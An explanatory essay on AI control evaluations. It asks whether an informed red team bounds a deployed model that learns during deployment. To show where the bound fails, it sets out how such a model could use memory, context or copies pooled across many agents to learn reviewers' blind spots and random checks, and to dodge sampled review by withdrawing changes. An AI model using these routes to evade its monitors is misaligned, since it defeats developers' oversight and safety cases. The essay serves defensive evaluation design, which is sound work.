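# Does a fully informed red team bound what a learning attacker can achieve?

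## What control evaluations test and what their red teams are told

AI control is the part of AI safety research that studies safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. It complements alignment, the effort to build models whose behaviour matches human intentions. Control researchers suppose that alignment may have failed and ask how much damage a model could then do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Why we're working on white box control* describes this as a worst-case assumption. Researchers can plan for that case without believing it is true of a particular model, much as a bank can require two signatures on a large transfer without suspecting any of its clerks.

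Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the field nascent in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey with more than 100 expert contributors. Most of the tools the field uses are older. A company that runs an AI system can inspect the model's input and output text, read its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering), or look for warning signs in its internal computations. It can confine the model to a sandbox, which limits the model's effect on the outside world. It can also require a person's approval for consequential steps, though Bengio and colleagues point out that this is often too slow and that people tend to trust automated systems more than they should. When something looks wrong, the company can block the output or shut the system down.

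Most of these tools also catch ordinary mistakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) treats such conventional monitoring separately from the harder problem of controlling a system that may try to undermine the controls. If a monitor misses one accidental error in a hundred, a developer can expect it to keep missing about that many, but a model trying to get past the monitor would look for the kind of error it misses. The miss rate on accidental errors is therefore a poor guide to deliberate attacks, and somebody has to attempt those attacks to test the monitor against them.

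The red team in a control evaluation attacks a protocol, the full set of rules for monitoring, checking and stopping an untrusted model's work. "Untrusted" means only that the developer has not been able to establish that the model is safe to leave unsupervised. A monitor, which can be a model or a person, reviews the untrusted model's actions and raises alarms. The protocol determines which actions the monitor sees, how suspicious an action must look before a person reads it, and what happens after that.

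### Playing the untrusted model

A control evaluation tests a protocol by having a red team play the untrusted model. In most AI testing, a red team instead acts as a malicious user might, looking for inputs that bring out bad behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, which summarises an April 2025 paper, describes a game in which the red team designs models that try to cause harm by subverting the controls, and a blue team builds the monitors and other protections.

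The usual set-up pairs a main task, the honest work the company wants the model to do, with a harmful side task, such as weakening the restrictions that protect the model's own files. The UK AI Security Institute wants test designers to be able to tell both teams what the possible side tasks are. It also wants side tasks that need no tools beyond those of the main task, since otherwise the blue team could catch every attack by flagging the unusual tool. Because both teams know what the attack might aim to do, the evaluation tests whether the red team can carry it out unnoticed.

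*AI Control Needs Redteaming* (Cooper-Stickland, 2025) describes how evaluators show the red team the design, measure how often the team succeeds on tasks that resemble deployment, and use that rate to estimate an upper bound on the deployed model's chances of doing harm. The estimate can then go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, which a developer or regulator may use to decide whether to deploy the system. If the estimate is too low, the developer may accept more risk than it intended. For example, if a red team succeeds in 2% of its attempts and the developer judges this tolerable, a deployed model that could succeed in 10% would carry five times the risk the developer meant to accept.

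That could happen if the model is a better attacker than the testers. Earlier work on control mostly tried to withstand the best attacks known to humans. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute argued that models of the near future would fall short of that standard, so developers could save money by fitting protocols to a model's known limits. This also assumes that limits measured before deployment still hold some months into it. (The Institute also judged that existing approaches would not suffice for systems whose capacity for such scheming vastly exceeds a human's.) But a deployed model that is only as skilled as the testers could still outperform them if it came to know something they did not, so what the testers know is part of the test's design.

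### Why the testers know the design

Evaluators usually tell the red team how the protocol works, following a rule much older than AI that defenders should assume the attacker knows their defenses. Withholding this information might make the test more realistic if the deployed model turned out to know little about its safeguards.

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, set out six requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). Armies had begun to send messages by telegraph, and they needed ciphers that many people could use in the field without large codebooks that an enemy could capture. The second requirement, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. The third concerns the key, the short piece of information that sets the cipher for a particular group of correspondents.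 They must be able to remember it without written notes and change it at will.

In 1949 Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, stated the principle as "the enemy knows the system." In his mathematical treatment, the enemy knows every transformation the cipher can apply and the probability with which the correspondents choose each key, and lacks only the key they chose. Practitioners have taken this literally. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reports a former official of the US National Computer Security Center as saying that the standard assumption was that the Kremlin had received serial number 1 of any new device.

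One argument for the principle is that replacing a design already in thousands of machines takes years, whereas changing a key takes almost no effort. If a system has to depend on a secret, the secret should be the part that its owners can most easily replace once it leaks.

This applies quite well to AI control, because a developer cannot list everything a model knows. Researchers publish their protocols, and the papers may end up in training data. An agent working inside a company may be able to read the documentation of the system that monitors it. It may even have helped to write that system. Casper and Mindermann report that in 2026 developers use their internal models across the whole organisation, including to automate safety evaluation and oversight. A protocol that holds only against a red team ignorant of its design relies on secrecy that nobody can guarantee. An informed red team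 tests the protocol without that secrecy. Its members know the design, including the probabilities of its random choices, but not how those choices will turn out in deployment.

That last exemption is Kerckhoffs's exemption of the key, and the whole dispute is about what counts as a key. A cipher leaves little room for dispute, because the designer says which part is the key and the users draw it at random from a known set. A key of N bits has 2^N possible values, so an attacker who tries them one by one needs about 2^(N−1) attempts on average, which for 128 bits is more than 10^38.

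A control protocol has no part labelled as the key. Suppose a person reads a random one in twenty of the changes a model makes to a company's software. The one-in-twenty rate is part of the design, and the red team knows it. The particular changes the person will read next week look more like a key. Other facts are harder to classify. A monitor may have a blind spot that nobody has noticed. It is built into the system, so Kerckhoffs's division makes it part of the design, but testers can't learn about it from a document. A red team may also not know which deployment tasks are honeypots (test tasks made to look like real opportunities for misconduct), or at what hours a certain reviewer gets careless. Facts like these can be hidden from the testers and still lack the strengths of a cryptographic key. There may be only a few possibilities, they may stay the same for months, and the attacker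 may be able to work them out from the responses it gets.

Nearly all standard attack models in cryptography assume that the attacker knows the system's design, and they differ in what else the attacker gets to see. The weakest attacker has only intercepted messages. A much stronger one can have messages of its own choosing encrypted, study the results, and use them to choose the next message. A cipher can resist the first attacker and fail against the second, even though both know the design equally well, because the second attacker's extra observations give it information about the key.

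### How a deployed model can learn

An AI model can use what it observes only if something carries that information forward to a later action. Systems in use in 2025 and 2026 do this in several ways, some of which keep the information much longer than others.

The most thorough kind of learning is a change to the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) defines continual learning as the ability to acquire and use knowledge gradually throughout a model's life, which typically requires the weights to change. It describes current language models as largely static, because learning new tasks tends to erode proficiency at old ones. One exception is Composer, a coding model that Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, retrains on its users' reactions. *Improving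 Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that each round collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), turns users' responses into a reward signal, adjusts the weights, and runs the new version through a set of tests. A round takes about five hours. For an earlier model that suggests code to programmers, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next. Jackson and colleagues also found that the training picked up unintended quirks in their reward calculation, which they then had to repair. In this kind of learning, the developer decides when the weights change and can test every version before release, but a control evaluation of one version does not cover the next.

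A model can also learn with its weights fixed, by rereading what has happened so far. Its context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5, a later version of Cursor's model, accepts up to 200,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. Anything in the window can shape the next action. If a reviewer queried three of a model's last fifty changes, and the queries are still in the window, the model can act on the pattern. When the window fills up, many systems use compaction, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as trying to pick out the most relevant information and keep only that. But *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) warns that compaction can silently drop safety instructions.

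An agent with stored memory writes notes to a file or database and reads them again in later sessions. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory kept in a file system, which the model handles with the same tools it uses for everything else. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) concerns agents that build up stored memory while serving many independent tasks over weeks or months. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) points out that one interaction can then influence behaviour long after its original context has disappeared. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), agents often lose dates and links to sources when they condense their logs into general rules. An agent might keep the rule that a certain reviewer skips test files but have no note of when that was true.

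Finally, experience can pass between copies. A company may run many copies of one model, and Anthropic's customers can let several agents share a memory store. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a scheduled process, "dreaming", which goes through past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns that a single agent could not see, and reorganises the memory. The customer can review the changes first or let them take effect automatically. One run can draw on up to 100 past sessions, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. Pooling on that scale can reveal rare events. If a monitor makes a particular mistake once in 200 reviews, a copy that goes through ten reviews will probably never meet it, but a hundred such copies go through a thousand reviews and can expect to meet it about five times. Retraining on users' reactions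 also pools experience, across everyone who uses the model.

Companies built these features to make agents more useful, and a model working against its developer would have them too. It would then be a learning attacker, one whose later actions depend on what it has observed during deployment. Practice might also make it more skilled in general, but the dispute over informed red teams is about what it could find out. According to the bounding argument, a learning attacker can discover only what an informed red team knew from the start, so it cannot do better than the red team's best result. The objection is that some of what it discovers, such as the outcome of a random choice, belongs to the key, which the red team was not given, and that this knowledge may let it exceed that result.

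## The argument that learning adds nothing

*Control Evaluations*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, gives three reasons why even human testers are likely to set an upper bound on what a deployed model can achieve: they can plan for weeks, they know every safeguard, and they can try again after a failure that might get a deployed model shut down. These are reasons to think the testers are probably better placed, despite the apparent advantage a deployed model gets from watching its safeguards for months after testing ends. The bounding argument also has a stricter form, which starts from the definition of a strategy and does not depend on the testers having more time.

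In decision theory, a strategy is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations the agent might have when it acts. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) calls this a "policy" and defines it as a mapping from observable histories to actions. A strategy can be written as a table with one row for each history. For a model that takes 50 actions and sees after each one only whether a reviewer queried it, the table would have about 10^15 rows.

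Every way of learning is already in one of these tables. Suppose a model tries a harmful change on each of two reviewers and then sends all its later ones to whichever reviewer missed it. A table can list the same actions row by row, with no reference to learning. This is true wherever the model stores what it learns. If a model retrains its weights every evening, its starting weights and update rule determine what it will do after any given history. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also describes systems that learn new tasks through memory as strategies. The trained memory keeps a running summary of what the system has observed, and the system acts much as if it were updating the odds in a probabilistic model. If a learner also makes some choices at random, its average result is an average over several tables, so that average can't beat the best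 of them.

The best strategy therefore does at least as well as any learner, since every learner is itself one of the candidates. As mathematics this is close to trivial. The difficulty is in getting from the best possible strategy to the best attack that a particular red team came up with in the weeks before a launch. That step needs five premises:

1. The test has the same tasks, length and feedback as deployment.
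2. The red team knows, or can learn during the test, whatever deployment would teach an attacker.
3. The red team finds the best attack that its knowledge allows.
4. The red team pursues the harm that the evaluation sets out to measure.
5. The protocol stays as it was in the test.

Some safety cases already state premises like these. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) deals with people who try to get dangerous help from a model, but much of it carries over. It assumes that the model behaves in the evaluation as it would in deployment, and that the red team is competent and its only incentive is to get past the safeguards. It also relies on experts to adjust for illegal strategies that a red team cannot carry out. For example, a hired tester can't use stolen accounts as a criminal could, so the tester searches for the best attack in a smaller set.

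Knowing a system fully doesn't guarantee finding the best attack on it. A red team might have the monitor's complete code and still miss the odd phrasing that gets an attack past the monitor. Similarly, chess players all know the rules and still lose games. Haugh and Wang (2014), in *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games*, point out that even when one side in a long game has fixed its strategy, the other side's best reply is often too hard to compute.

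Whether the premise about harm holds depends partly on how the developer pays its testers. If it pays them for each flaw they report, they have a reason to collect many small ones, while the safety case depends on finding the worst one. The protocol may also change soon after it is tested, because the developer replaces the monitor or because reviewers get tired of false alarms and start approving changes without reading them.

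A developer can meet some of these premises by spending money. It can run the test for as long as the deployment and avoid changing the protocol afterwards. Showing that the red team has found the best attack is much harder, because it requires an independent estimate of how good the best attack is.

### What an attack can achieve with and without feedback

The premise about feedback is easy to overlook, and a red team can satisfy all the others and still fall short because of it. To see why, let D stand for everything about a deployment that the attacker does not know at the outset, including the draws. The attacker does know the odds of each possible D. It takes a fixed number of actions, and after each one it receives feedback that depends on D and on its actions so far. H(a, D) is the harm that a sequence of actions a does when the hidden facts are D, and E[ ] stands for an average over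 the possible values of D. Three values then describe how much harm an attacker could do on average:

- F is the value of the best fixed plan, a sequence of actions that the attacker settles in advance: F = max over a of E[H(a, D)].
- R is the value of the best strategy that reacts to its history: R = max over strategies s of E[H(s, D)].
- C is the value for a clairvoyant attacker, who knows D before acting: C = E[max over a of H(a, D)].

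The three values always satisfy F ≤ R ≤ C. A fixed plan is a strategy that ignores its history, so the best strategy does at least as well as the best fixed plan. (Boutilier and colleagues note that when an agent observes nothing, its policy depends only on its own past actions and the time, which makes it a sort of timetable.) To compare R with C, suppose the hidden facts are d. Any strategy then produces some sequence of actions. The clairvoyant attacker knows d and picks the most harmful sequence for it, so the strategy can't do more harm than that. This is true for every d and therefore also on average. Haugh and Wang put the same point in terms of information. Someone with more information can use any strategy open to someone with less by ignoring the extra.

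The three values can differ widely even in a small example. Suppose an attacking model submits two harmful changes for review and can choose the reviewer for each. One of the two reviewers catches everything and the other catches nothing, and the model has no information about which is which. A fixed plan gets one change through on average, whether it uses the same reviewer twice or each reviewer once, so F is 1. A model that reacts can send the first change to either reviewer, then use the same reviewer again if the change passed and switch if it did not. Half the time it gets both changes through and half the time only the second, so R is 1.5. A clairvoyant attacker gets both through every time, so C is 2.

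The difference of 0.5 between F and R is known in decision theory as the value of information. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, defines this as the difference in expected results between the best possible agent and one that plans as if it could never update its beliefs.

Multiplying a fixed plan's result by a constant safety margin, such as two, does not correct for this in general. Rubinstein and Singla (2026), in *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First*, study a problem in which someone may inspect only certain combinations of n items, and may keep only certain combinations of those inspected. They constructed cases where a policy that chooses each inspection based on the results of earlier ones beats every policy that fixes its inspections in advance. The factor between them grows nearly as fast as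 the square of the logarithm of n, so with enough items it exceeds any constant margin.

A red team can be subject to this limit without anyone noticing, because the testers may get plenty of feedback while the attack they submit gets none. Suppose the evaluators run one task at a time and clear the attacking model's memory in between. The testers can study every run and improve their attack for weeks, perhaps until the plan is excellent. But if a reviewer is careless on Monday, the model has no record of it on Tuesday and can't use it to target that reviewer again. The attack therefore achieves at most F over the whole series of tasks.

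The deployed model, with its notes and its context window, can achieve up to R. In the example with the two reviewers, the red team would report an average of one harmful change and the deployed model would manage 1.5, even though the red team knew all the odds and searched perfectly. The red team's result would therefore be too low to serve as a bound. Evaluators could fix this by letting the red team submit an attack that reacts to the feedback it would get in deployment, and by providing that feedback in the test. They could also reveal the draws to the red team and aim for C, which is safe as a bound but may be far too high.

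### Guards who draw afresh each night

In some situations F and R are equal, so the bounding argument holds exactly and even a red team without feedback can get the right answer. Suppose nine teams of guards protect ten warehouses, one team to a warehouse. Each evening the guards choose at random which warehouse to leave uncovered, with equal odds and independently of earlier evenings. An intruder tries one warehouse a night and gets in if it is uncovered. Otherwise the guards turn the intruder away, and the intruder can come back the next night.

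The intruder has a 10% chance of success on its first night. Suppose it then records where the guards are every night for three years. It may notice that warehouse 4 has been guarded for the last 40 nights and decide that warehouse 4 is due to be left unguarded. Its chance there is still 10%, the same as at every other warehouse. A red team that knew the rule but had never watched the guards would also succeed 10% of the time. The guards could not lower this figure by choosing different odds. They have nine teams for ten warehouses, so the ten probabilities of cover add up to nine, and at least one warehouse must be guarded on 90% of nights or fewer.

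The warehouse example is a simple two-player zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. Let M(i, j) be the harm when the defender takes option i and the attacker takes option j. A mix assigns a probability to each of a player's options. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that every finite game of this kind has a value v such that the defender has a mix that keeps the average harm at or below v whatever the attacker does, and the attacker has a mix that keeps it at or above v whatever the defender does. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* states the theorem as the claim that playing first and revealing one's mix is no disadvantage. The defender in such a game is therefore no worse off for following Kerckhoffs's principle.

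The theorem covers a single round, but it extends to an attacker who learns over many. Suppose the defender makes a fresh draw from its optimal mix p in every round, and let h be the attacker's transcript before a given round. The transcript may depend on earlier draws and on the attacker's own coin flips, but it is independent of the draw in this round. So whatever option j the attacker chooses after seeing h, the defender still takes option i with probability p(i), and the average harm in the round is the sum over i of p(i) × M(i, j), which is at most v. Since this holds after every transcript, the average total harm over T rounds is at most T × v.

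An informed red team can reach that total. Against the mix p, at least one of the attacker's options does exactly v harm on average, and a red team that knows p can work out which. Choosing that option in every round is a fixed plan that does T × v harm on average, so F = R = T × v. In the warehouse game v is 0.1, so F and R are both three break-ins over 30 nights. C is 30, because a clairvoyant intruder gets in every night.

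The proof holds however clever the attacker is and however long it has watched, but it requires that nothing that happens in one round changes the options or the stakes in another. Even if the defender's mix is not optimal, learning cannot take an attacker past a fully informed red team. Suppose the guards still make a fresh draw every evening, but leave warehouse 3 uncovered on 28% of nights and each of the others on 8%. An intruder that picks at random starts with a 10% success rate, which climbs towards 28% as it discovers the pattern. A red team that knows the odds goes to warehouse 3 from the first night and succeeds 28% of the time. The intruder has learned something useful but has only caught up with the red team, which is why the bounding argument is so persuasive.

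The same question arises with the software that the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service use to randomise their patrols. Most of the research behind such software assumes that an attacker knows the probability of each patrol exactly, but a real attacker might have watched only a few patrols. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, proved that in a zero-sum game, a defender who plans for a fully informed attacker does at least as well, on average, if the attacker has seen only k patrols. As in the warehouse example, this is because a fully informed attacker could have picked any target that the less informed attacker picks.

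A defender who plans for the stronger attacker does give something up, since a defender who knew k could sometimes exploit the attacker's ignorance. Blum and colleagues showed that this loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, so it falls by about half when the attacker watches four times as long. The result depends on the game being zero-sum. In a game that isn't, they found that the loss can stay close to half a point, on a scale from −1 to 1, even for large k.

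The guarantee for repeated play applies to averages, and an intruder can still be lucky. Over 30 nights, the intruder has about a 7% chance of six or more break-ins, when three are expected. The length of the test matters even more. If a single break-in would be a disaster, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one, which over 30 nights is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. Learning can't raise this chance, because after any number of failures the next attempt still fails nine times in ten. But a red team that tests a single night and reports 10% has not bounded the risk over a month. The number of attackers matters too. Ten copies of the intruder, one at each warehouse, would be certain to find the gap on the first night, so a test with one copy is a poor guide to the risk in a deployment with ten.

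Computer scientists know the intruder's problem as string guessing. A player guesses the next character in a sequence and learns after each guess what the character was. Mikkelsen (2015), in *Randomization can be as helpful as a glimpse of the future*, shows that the lowest achievable error rate for an alphabet of q characters is (q − 1)/q, which is 90% for ten characters. By his formula, to double its success rate from 10% to 20%, an intruder would need at least 0.064 bits of advance information about the sequence a night, or about 23 bits a year, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Records of past nights contain none of this information. But 23 bits is very little, and for long sequences his formula is close to the exact requirement, so guards who reveal even a small hint about the coming night every week or two could lose much of their protection.

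All five premises hold in heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with about 3 × 10^14 decision points. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) computed a strategy for the game that loses, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the game's unit of stakes) per hand to a worst-case opponent, who knows the strategy and replies to it perfectly. If someone played that perfect reply for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, the computed strategy would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of coming out ahead. An opponent who had to learn the strategy by playing against it would do no better on average than one who knew it from the first hand, because the cards are reshuffled for each hand and the strategy never changes.

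In poker, then, a test against a fully informed opponent does bound what a learner can achieve. But researchers had long thought that computing the best reply was intractable for a game of that size, and Bowling and colleagues could do it only because the game has regularities that reduce the computation. Nobody can compute the best reply to an office of reviewers.

A defender may also get the frequencies right without drawing afresh each time. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who uses each move a third of the time but in a predictable pattern. An opponent who only counts moves will find no weakness, but one who spots the pattern can win every round. Guards who left the warehouses uncovered in strict rotation would have the same problem. Each warehouse would still have cover on 90% of nights, as before, but an intruder that had worked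 out the rotation would get in every night.

People find it hard to avoid such patterns. In theory, the direction of a tennis serve should not depend on earlier serves, because the receiver could exploit any connection. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) tested this in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, using nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 professional matches. The men's rates of winning points fitted the theory remarkably well, but both men's and women's serves were serially correlated, so earlier serves gave some information about the next one. The correlation was weaker among higher-ranked men than lower-ranked men. If professionals with large sums at stake leave such patterns, a reviewer who picks "at random" which changes to read probably does too, so a protocol that relies on fresh draws should use a random number generator. Even a perfect generator helps only if the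 guards use it every night. If they drew once and kept the result, an intruder who broke in successfully once would know where to go from then on.

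## Random draws: knowing the rule and knowing the result

Suppose the guards draw lots only once, on the first evening, and leave the same warehouse unguarded every night. The written rule hardly changes. Each warehouse still has a 10% chance of being the unguarded one, and a red team that has read the rule knows this.

Every fixed plan averages three break-ins, so F is still 3, as it was against fresh draws. An intruder that tries warehouse 4 on all 30 nights has a 10% chance of 30 break-ins and otherwise gets none, while one that goes round all ten warehouses three times gets exactly three. But an intruder that can safely watch the guards for an evening before it starts will see which warehouse they leave alone and then get in every night, so R is now 30, the same as C.

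An intruder that can't watch and has to learn by trying does almost as well. It tries a different warehouse each night until it finds the open one, which takes 5.5 nights on average, and returns there for the rest of the month. If the guards only turn it away when it fails, it averages 25.5 break-ins. If they arrest it after its first failure, the average falls back to three, because it has a one in ten chance of finding the open warehouse on the first night and can't try again if it doesn't.

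The red team's result depends on how the test is set up. If the evaluators restart the whole system before every attempt, they draw a new uncovered warehouse each time. This turns the kept draw into a fresh one, and even a perfect red team will report 10%. If they keep one draw for the whole test and let the attack react, the red team will find the 25.5% or 30%. This holds even if the developer draws again before launch, because the testers' method of finding the gap still works, although the location they found is no longer useful.

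### What an adversary sees before it acts

Computer scientists have had names for these different attackers since about 1990. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, study algorithms that must answer each request before they see the next one. An adversary chooses the requests, and it must also serve them itself. The algorithm's score is its own cost divided by the adversary's cost for the same requests, so a low ratio is good for the algorithm. They define three adversaries:

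- The oblivious adversary writes down the whole sequence of requests in advance. It knows the algorithm's description but not its coin flips, and it serves the sequence in the cheapest possible way.
- The adaptive online adversary chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's answers to the earlier ones, but it has to serve each request itself straight away.
- The adaptive offline adversary also reacts to the answers, but it waits until the end and then serves the whole sequence in the cheapest way.

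An informed red team whose attack gets no feedback corresponds to the oblivious adversary, while a learning attacker is closer to the adaptive adversaries.

The standard example is paging. A computer's cache is a small, fast memory that holds K pages. When a program requests a page that is not in the cache, called a miss, the computer has to fetch it from slower storage. Performance is measured by the number of fetches. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiny cache that holds one of two pages and, after every miss, chooses at random which of them to hold next. An adversary that writes down n requests in advance has a 1/2^n chance of making all of them miss, about one in a thousand for ten requests. An adversary that sees which page is in the cache can make every request miss by always requesting the other page.

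For a cache of K pages, the best ratio a randomised algorithm can achieve against an oblivious adversary is the harmonic number H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. No deterministic algorithm can do better than K. When K is 100, these ratios are about 5.2 and 100. The ratio of 100 comes from a program that uses 101 pages and always asks for the one missing from the cache, which forces a fetch on every request. Someone who knew the whole sequence in advance could throw out whichever page the program would need last, and would fetch only about once in every 100 requests. An oblivious adversary facing a randomised algorithm can't always ask for the missing page, because it doesn't know which of the 101 pages is missing.

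Ben-David and colleagues proved two theorems about how much of this advantage remains when the adversary can react. The first is that if a randomised algorithm achieves some ratio against every adaptive offline adversary, then some deterministic algorithm achieves the same ratio. The proof treats the problem as a two-player game. Either the adversary has a way of choosing requests that pushes every deterministic algorithm above that ratio, or some deterministic algorithm stays within it whatever the adversary does. A randomised algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones, so a method that pushed all of them above the ratio would push the randomised algorithm above it on average too. If the randomised algorithm achieves the ratio, the adversary therefore has no such method, and some deterministic algorithm must achieve the ratio as well. In paging with K = 100, randomness can't get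 the ratio below 100 against this adversary.

The second theorem says that if an algorithm G achieves a ratio of c against adaptive online adversaries, and some algorithm H achieves d against oblivious ones, then G's ratio against adaptive offline adversaries is at most c × d. To prove it, Ben-David and colleagues imagine an adversary that reacts to G but serves its own requests by running H with separate coin flips. G's cost is at most c times H's. The requests depend on G's coin flips but not on H's, so for H they are as good as fixed in advance, and H's cost is at most d times the optimum.

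Paging shows that the product can occur. An algorithm that throws out a page at random has a ratio of K against adaptive online adversaries, but an adaptive offline adversary can raise it to K × H_K, or about 519 when K is 100. A deterministic rule that throws out the least recently used page has a ratio of at most 100 for the same K. A defender who relies on random draws can therefore do worse than one who follows a predictable rule, if the attacker sees the results of the draws.

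A deterministic algorithm makes no random draws for an attacker to discover, so adaptive adversaries are no stronger against it than oblivious ones. The bounding argument then holds exactly, but the bound is 100 instead of 5.2. Likewise, if the guards followed a fixed rotation, a red team that knew the rotation would do as well as an intruder who had worked it out.

An attacker can also benefit from a draw that it never sees. Chen and colleagues describe a program that flips a coin and reads an adversary's choices, in order, from a list written in advance. On heads, the program stores the next entry as z. On tails, it uses the next entry for some other purpose and stores the one after that as z. If the list is "heads, tails", z matches the coin every time, even though the adversary wrote the list before the flip. Something similar could happen in a control evaluation that wipes the attacking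 model's memory between tasks. If each random check uses up one of the model's turns, the checks that take place affect which tasks the later actions in a prepared list fall on.

### Fresh draws that leave something behind

Fresh draws protected the warehouses because nothing carried over from one night to the next. But many random choices have lasting effects. An attacker still can't predict the next draw in these cases, though it can see the effects of earlier draws and choose its next action accordingly.

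Random sampling is a simple case. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker submits numbers between 0 and 1, one at a time, and a sampler flips a new coin for each to decide whether to keep it. The attacker begins with 0.5. If the sampler keeps it, the attacker submits only higher numbers from then on, and if not, only lower ones. The attacker continues this way, always submitting the midpoint of the remaining range. Each new number is then higher than everything in the sample and lower than everything the sampler rejected. The final sample therefore consists of the smallest numbers in the stream, although every coin was fair and the attacker predicted none of the flips.

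The attack needs numbers with more and more digits, since after 100 steps neighbouring ones differ by less than 10^−30. The attack distorts the numbers' ranks much more than their sizes. Sampling resists attack much better when the data has a limited number of possible values. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work that found sampling quite robust to adaptive attackers if the sample is slightly larger.

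*Tight Bounds on the Cost of Adaptivity for the Meyerson Sketch* (Cohen, Gribelyuk and colleagues, 2026) works out how much an attacker can gain in a problem of this kind. Suppose a delivery company's customers appear one at a time in different places. For each customer, the company either opens a depot at the customer's location, at a price f, or serves the customer from the nearest existing depot, at a cost equal to the distance d. The Meyerson sketch is a rule that opens a depot with probability d/f, or with certainty if d exceeds f. It makes a new random draw for each customer, but the depots stay open and anyone can see where they are.

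An attacker who can see the depots and decides where the next customer appears may leave the company with a large bill, but the same customers might have been expensive even if the attacker hadn't reacted to the depots. To measure the effect of reacting, Cohen and colleagues take the sequence of customers the attacker produced and run the rule on it again with new coins. The ratio of the original run's average cost to the replay's average cost shows how much the attacker gained by reacting to the first set of coins.

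They proved that this ratio is at most on the order of log Δ / log log Δ, where Δ is the largest distance between customers divided by the smallest, and they constructed attacks that reach this order. The same limit applies to an attacker who wants to push the cost down. The limit does not depend on the number of customers, and raising Δ from a million to a trillion increases it by only about 60%.

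In the attack on costs, the attacker first looks for a spot where the original run has no depot but the replay almost certainly will. To find one, the attacker waits until the original run happens to open a depot, then sends many customers to a spot right beside it. The original run can serve them cheaply from that depot and may well not open another. The replay probably lacks that depot, so it will sooner or later open one at the customers' spot.

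The attacker then sends customers to a series of places, each much closer to the spot than the last, and stays at each place until the original run opens a depot there. The original run pays for a depot at every place, while the replay serves most of these customers cheaply from the depot it already has. The series has to end because each new depot is close to the spot, so the next customer must be much closer still to be expensive again, and the distance can shrink only so many times before it reaches the minimum.

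This result relates F to R. The replay's coins are independent of the sequence of customers, so the replay's average cost is at most F, the cost under the best fixed plan. If the original run costs at most ρ times as much as the replay, then R is at most ρ × F. A red team that had found the best fixed plan and knew the range of distances could multiply its result by ρ to get a valid bound.

That guarantee covers the company's total bill. The cost of serving customers from a distance, taken alone, can be larger in the original run than in the replay by a factor of at least the order of Δ, and nobody has proved an upper limit. Cohen and colleagues showed this gap with a specially constructed set of points, where the attacker only moves cost from one part of the bill to another and the total is no higher than in the replay. An evaluation that tracked a single kind of harm might therefore show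 a huge gain from learning even when the total harm had not increased.

Fresh random draws give far less protection if the attacker can undo a draw it dislikes. Suppose a program estimates how many items are in a database by keeping each new item in a sample with probability 5% and multiplying the sample size by 20. An attacker adds 1,000 items and deletes each one that it sees enter the sample. About 950 items are left, but the sample is empty, so the estimate is zero. Replaying the same additions and deletions with new random draws would give an estimate of about 950. Cohen and colleagues report that the gap in this kind of sampling has no upper limit. Similarly, a model could defeat a check on a random one in twenty of its changes if it could withdraw any change chosen for review and submit it again.

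They also describe a sampler for which the gap is zero. It flips one coin for each distinct item when the item first appears, and never flips again for that item or removes it. The average sample size is the same fraction of the number of distinct items in both runs, whatever the attacker does. The coin is a kept draw, but no later action can change what it contributes to the count.

### Draws made once and reused

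The best-studied examples of kept draws are linear sketches, which summarise a long list of numbers by a few weighted sums. An internet provider might use one to track traffic from millions of addresses without storing a counter for each. Woodruff and Zhou describe a classic version in which the program gives each address a random sign, plus or minus, and keeps one running total. Each packet adds one to the total if its address's sign is plus and subtracts one if it is minus. For any traffic fixed in advance, the square of the total equals, on average, the sum of the squares of the addresses' packet counts, a standard measure of how concentrated the traffic is. The program has to draw the signs once and keep them, because an address needs the same sign every time it appears.

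Now suppose an attacker who never sees the signs sends one packet from each of 1,000 addresses in turn, checks the estimate after each, and cancels the packet if the estimate fell. About 500 packets will remain, all with the same sign. The true sum of squares is then about 500, but the total is about 500 or −500, so the estimate is about 250,000. A red team that knew the whole program except the signs, and had to choose its 500 addresses in advance, would get an average estimate of 500, which is correct.

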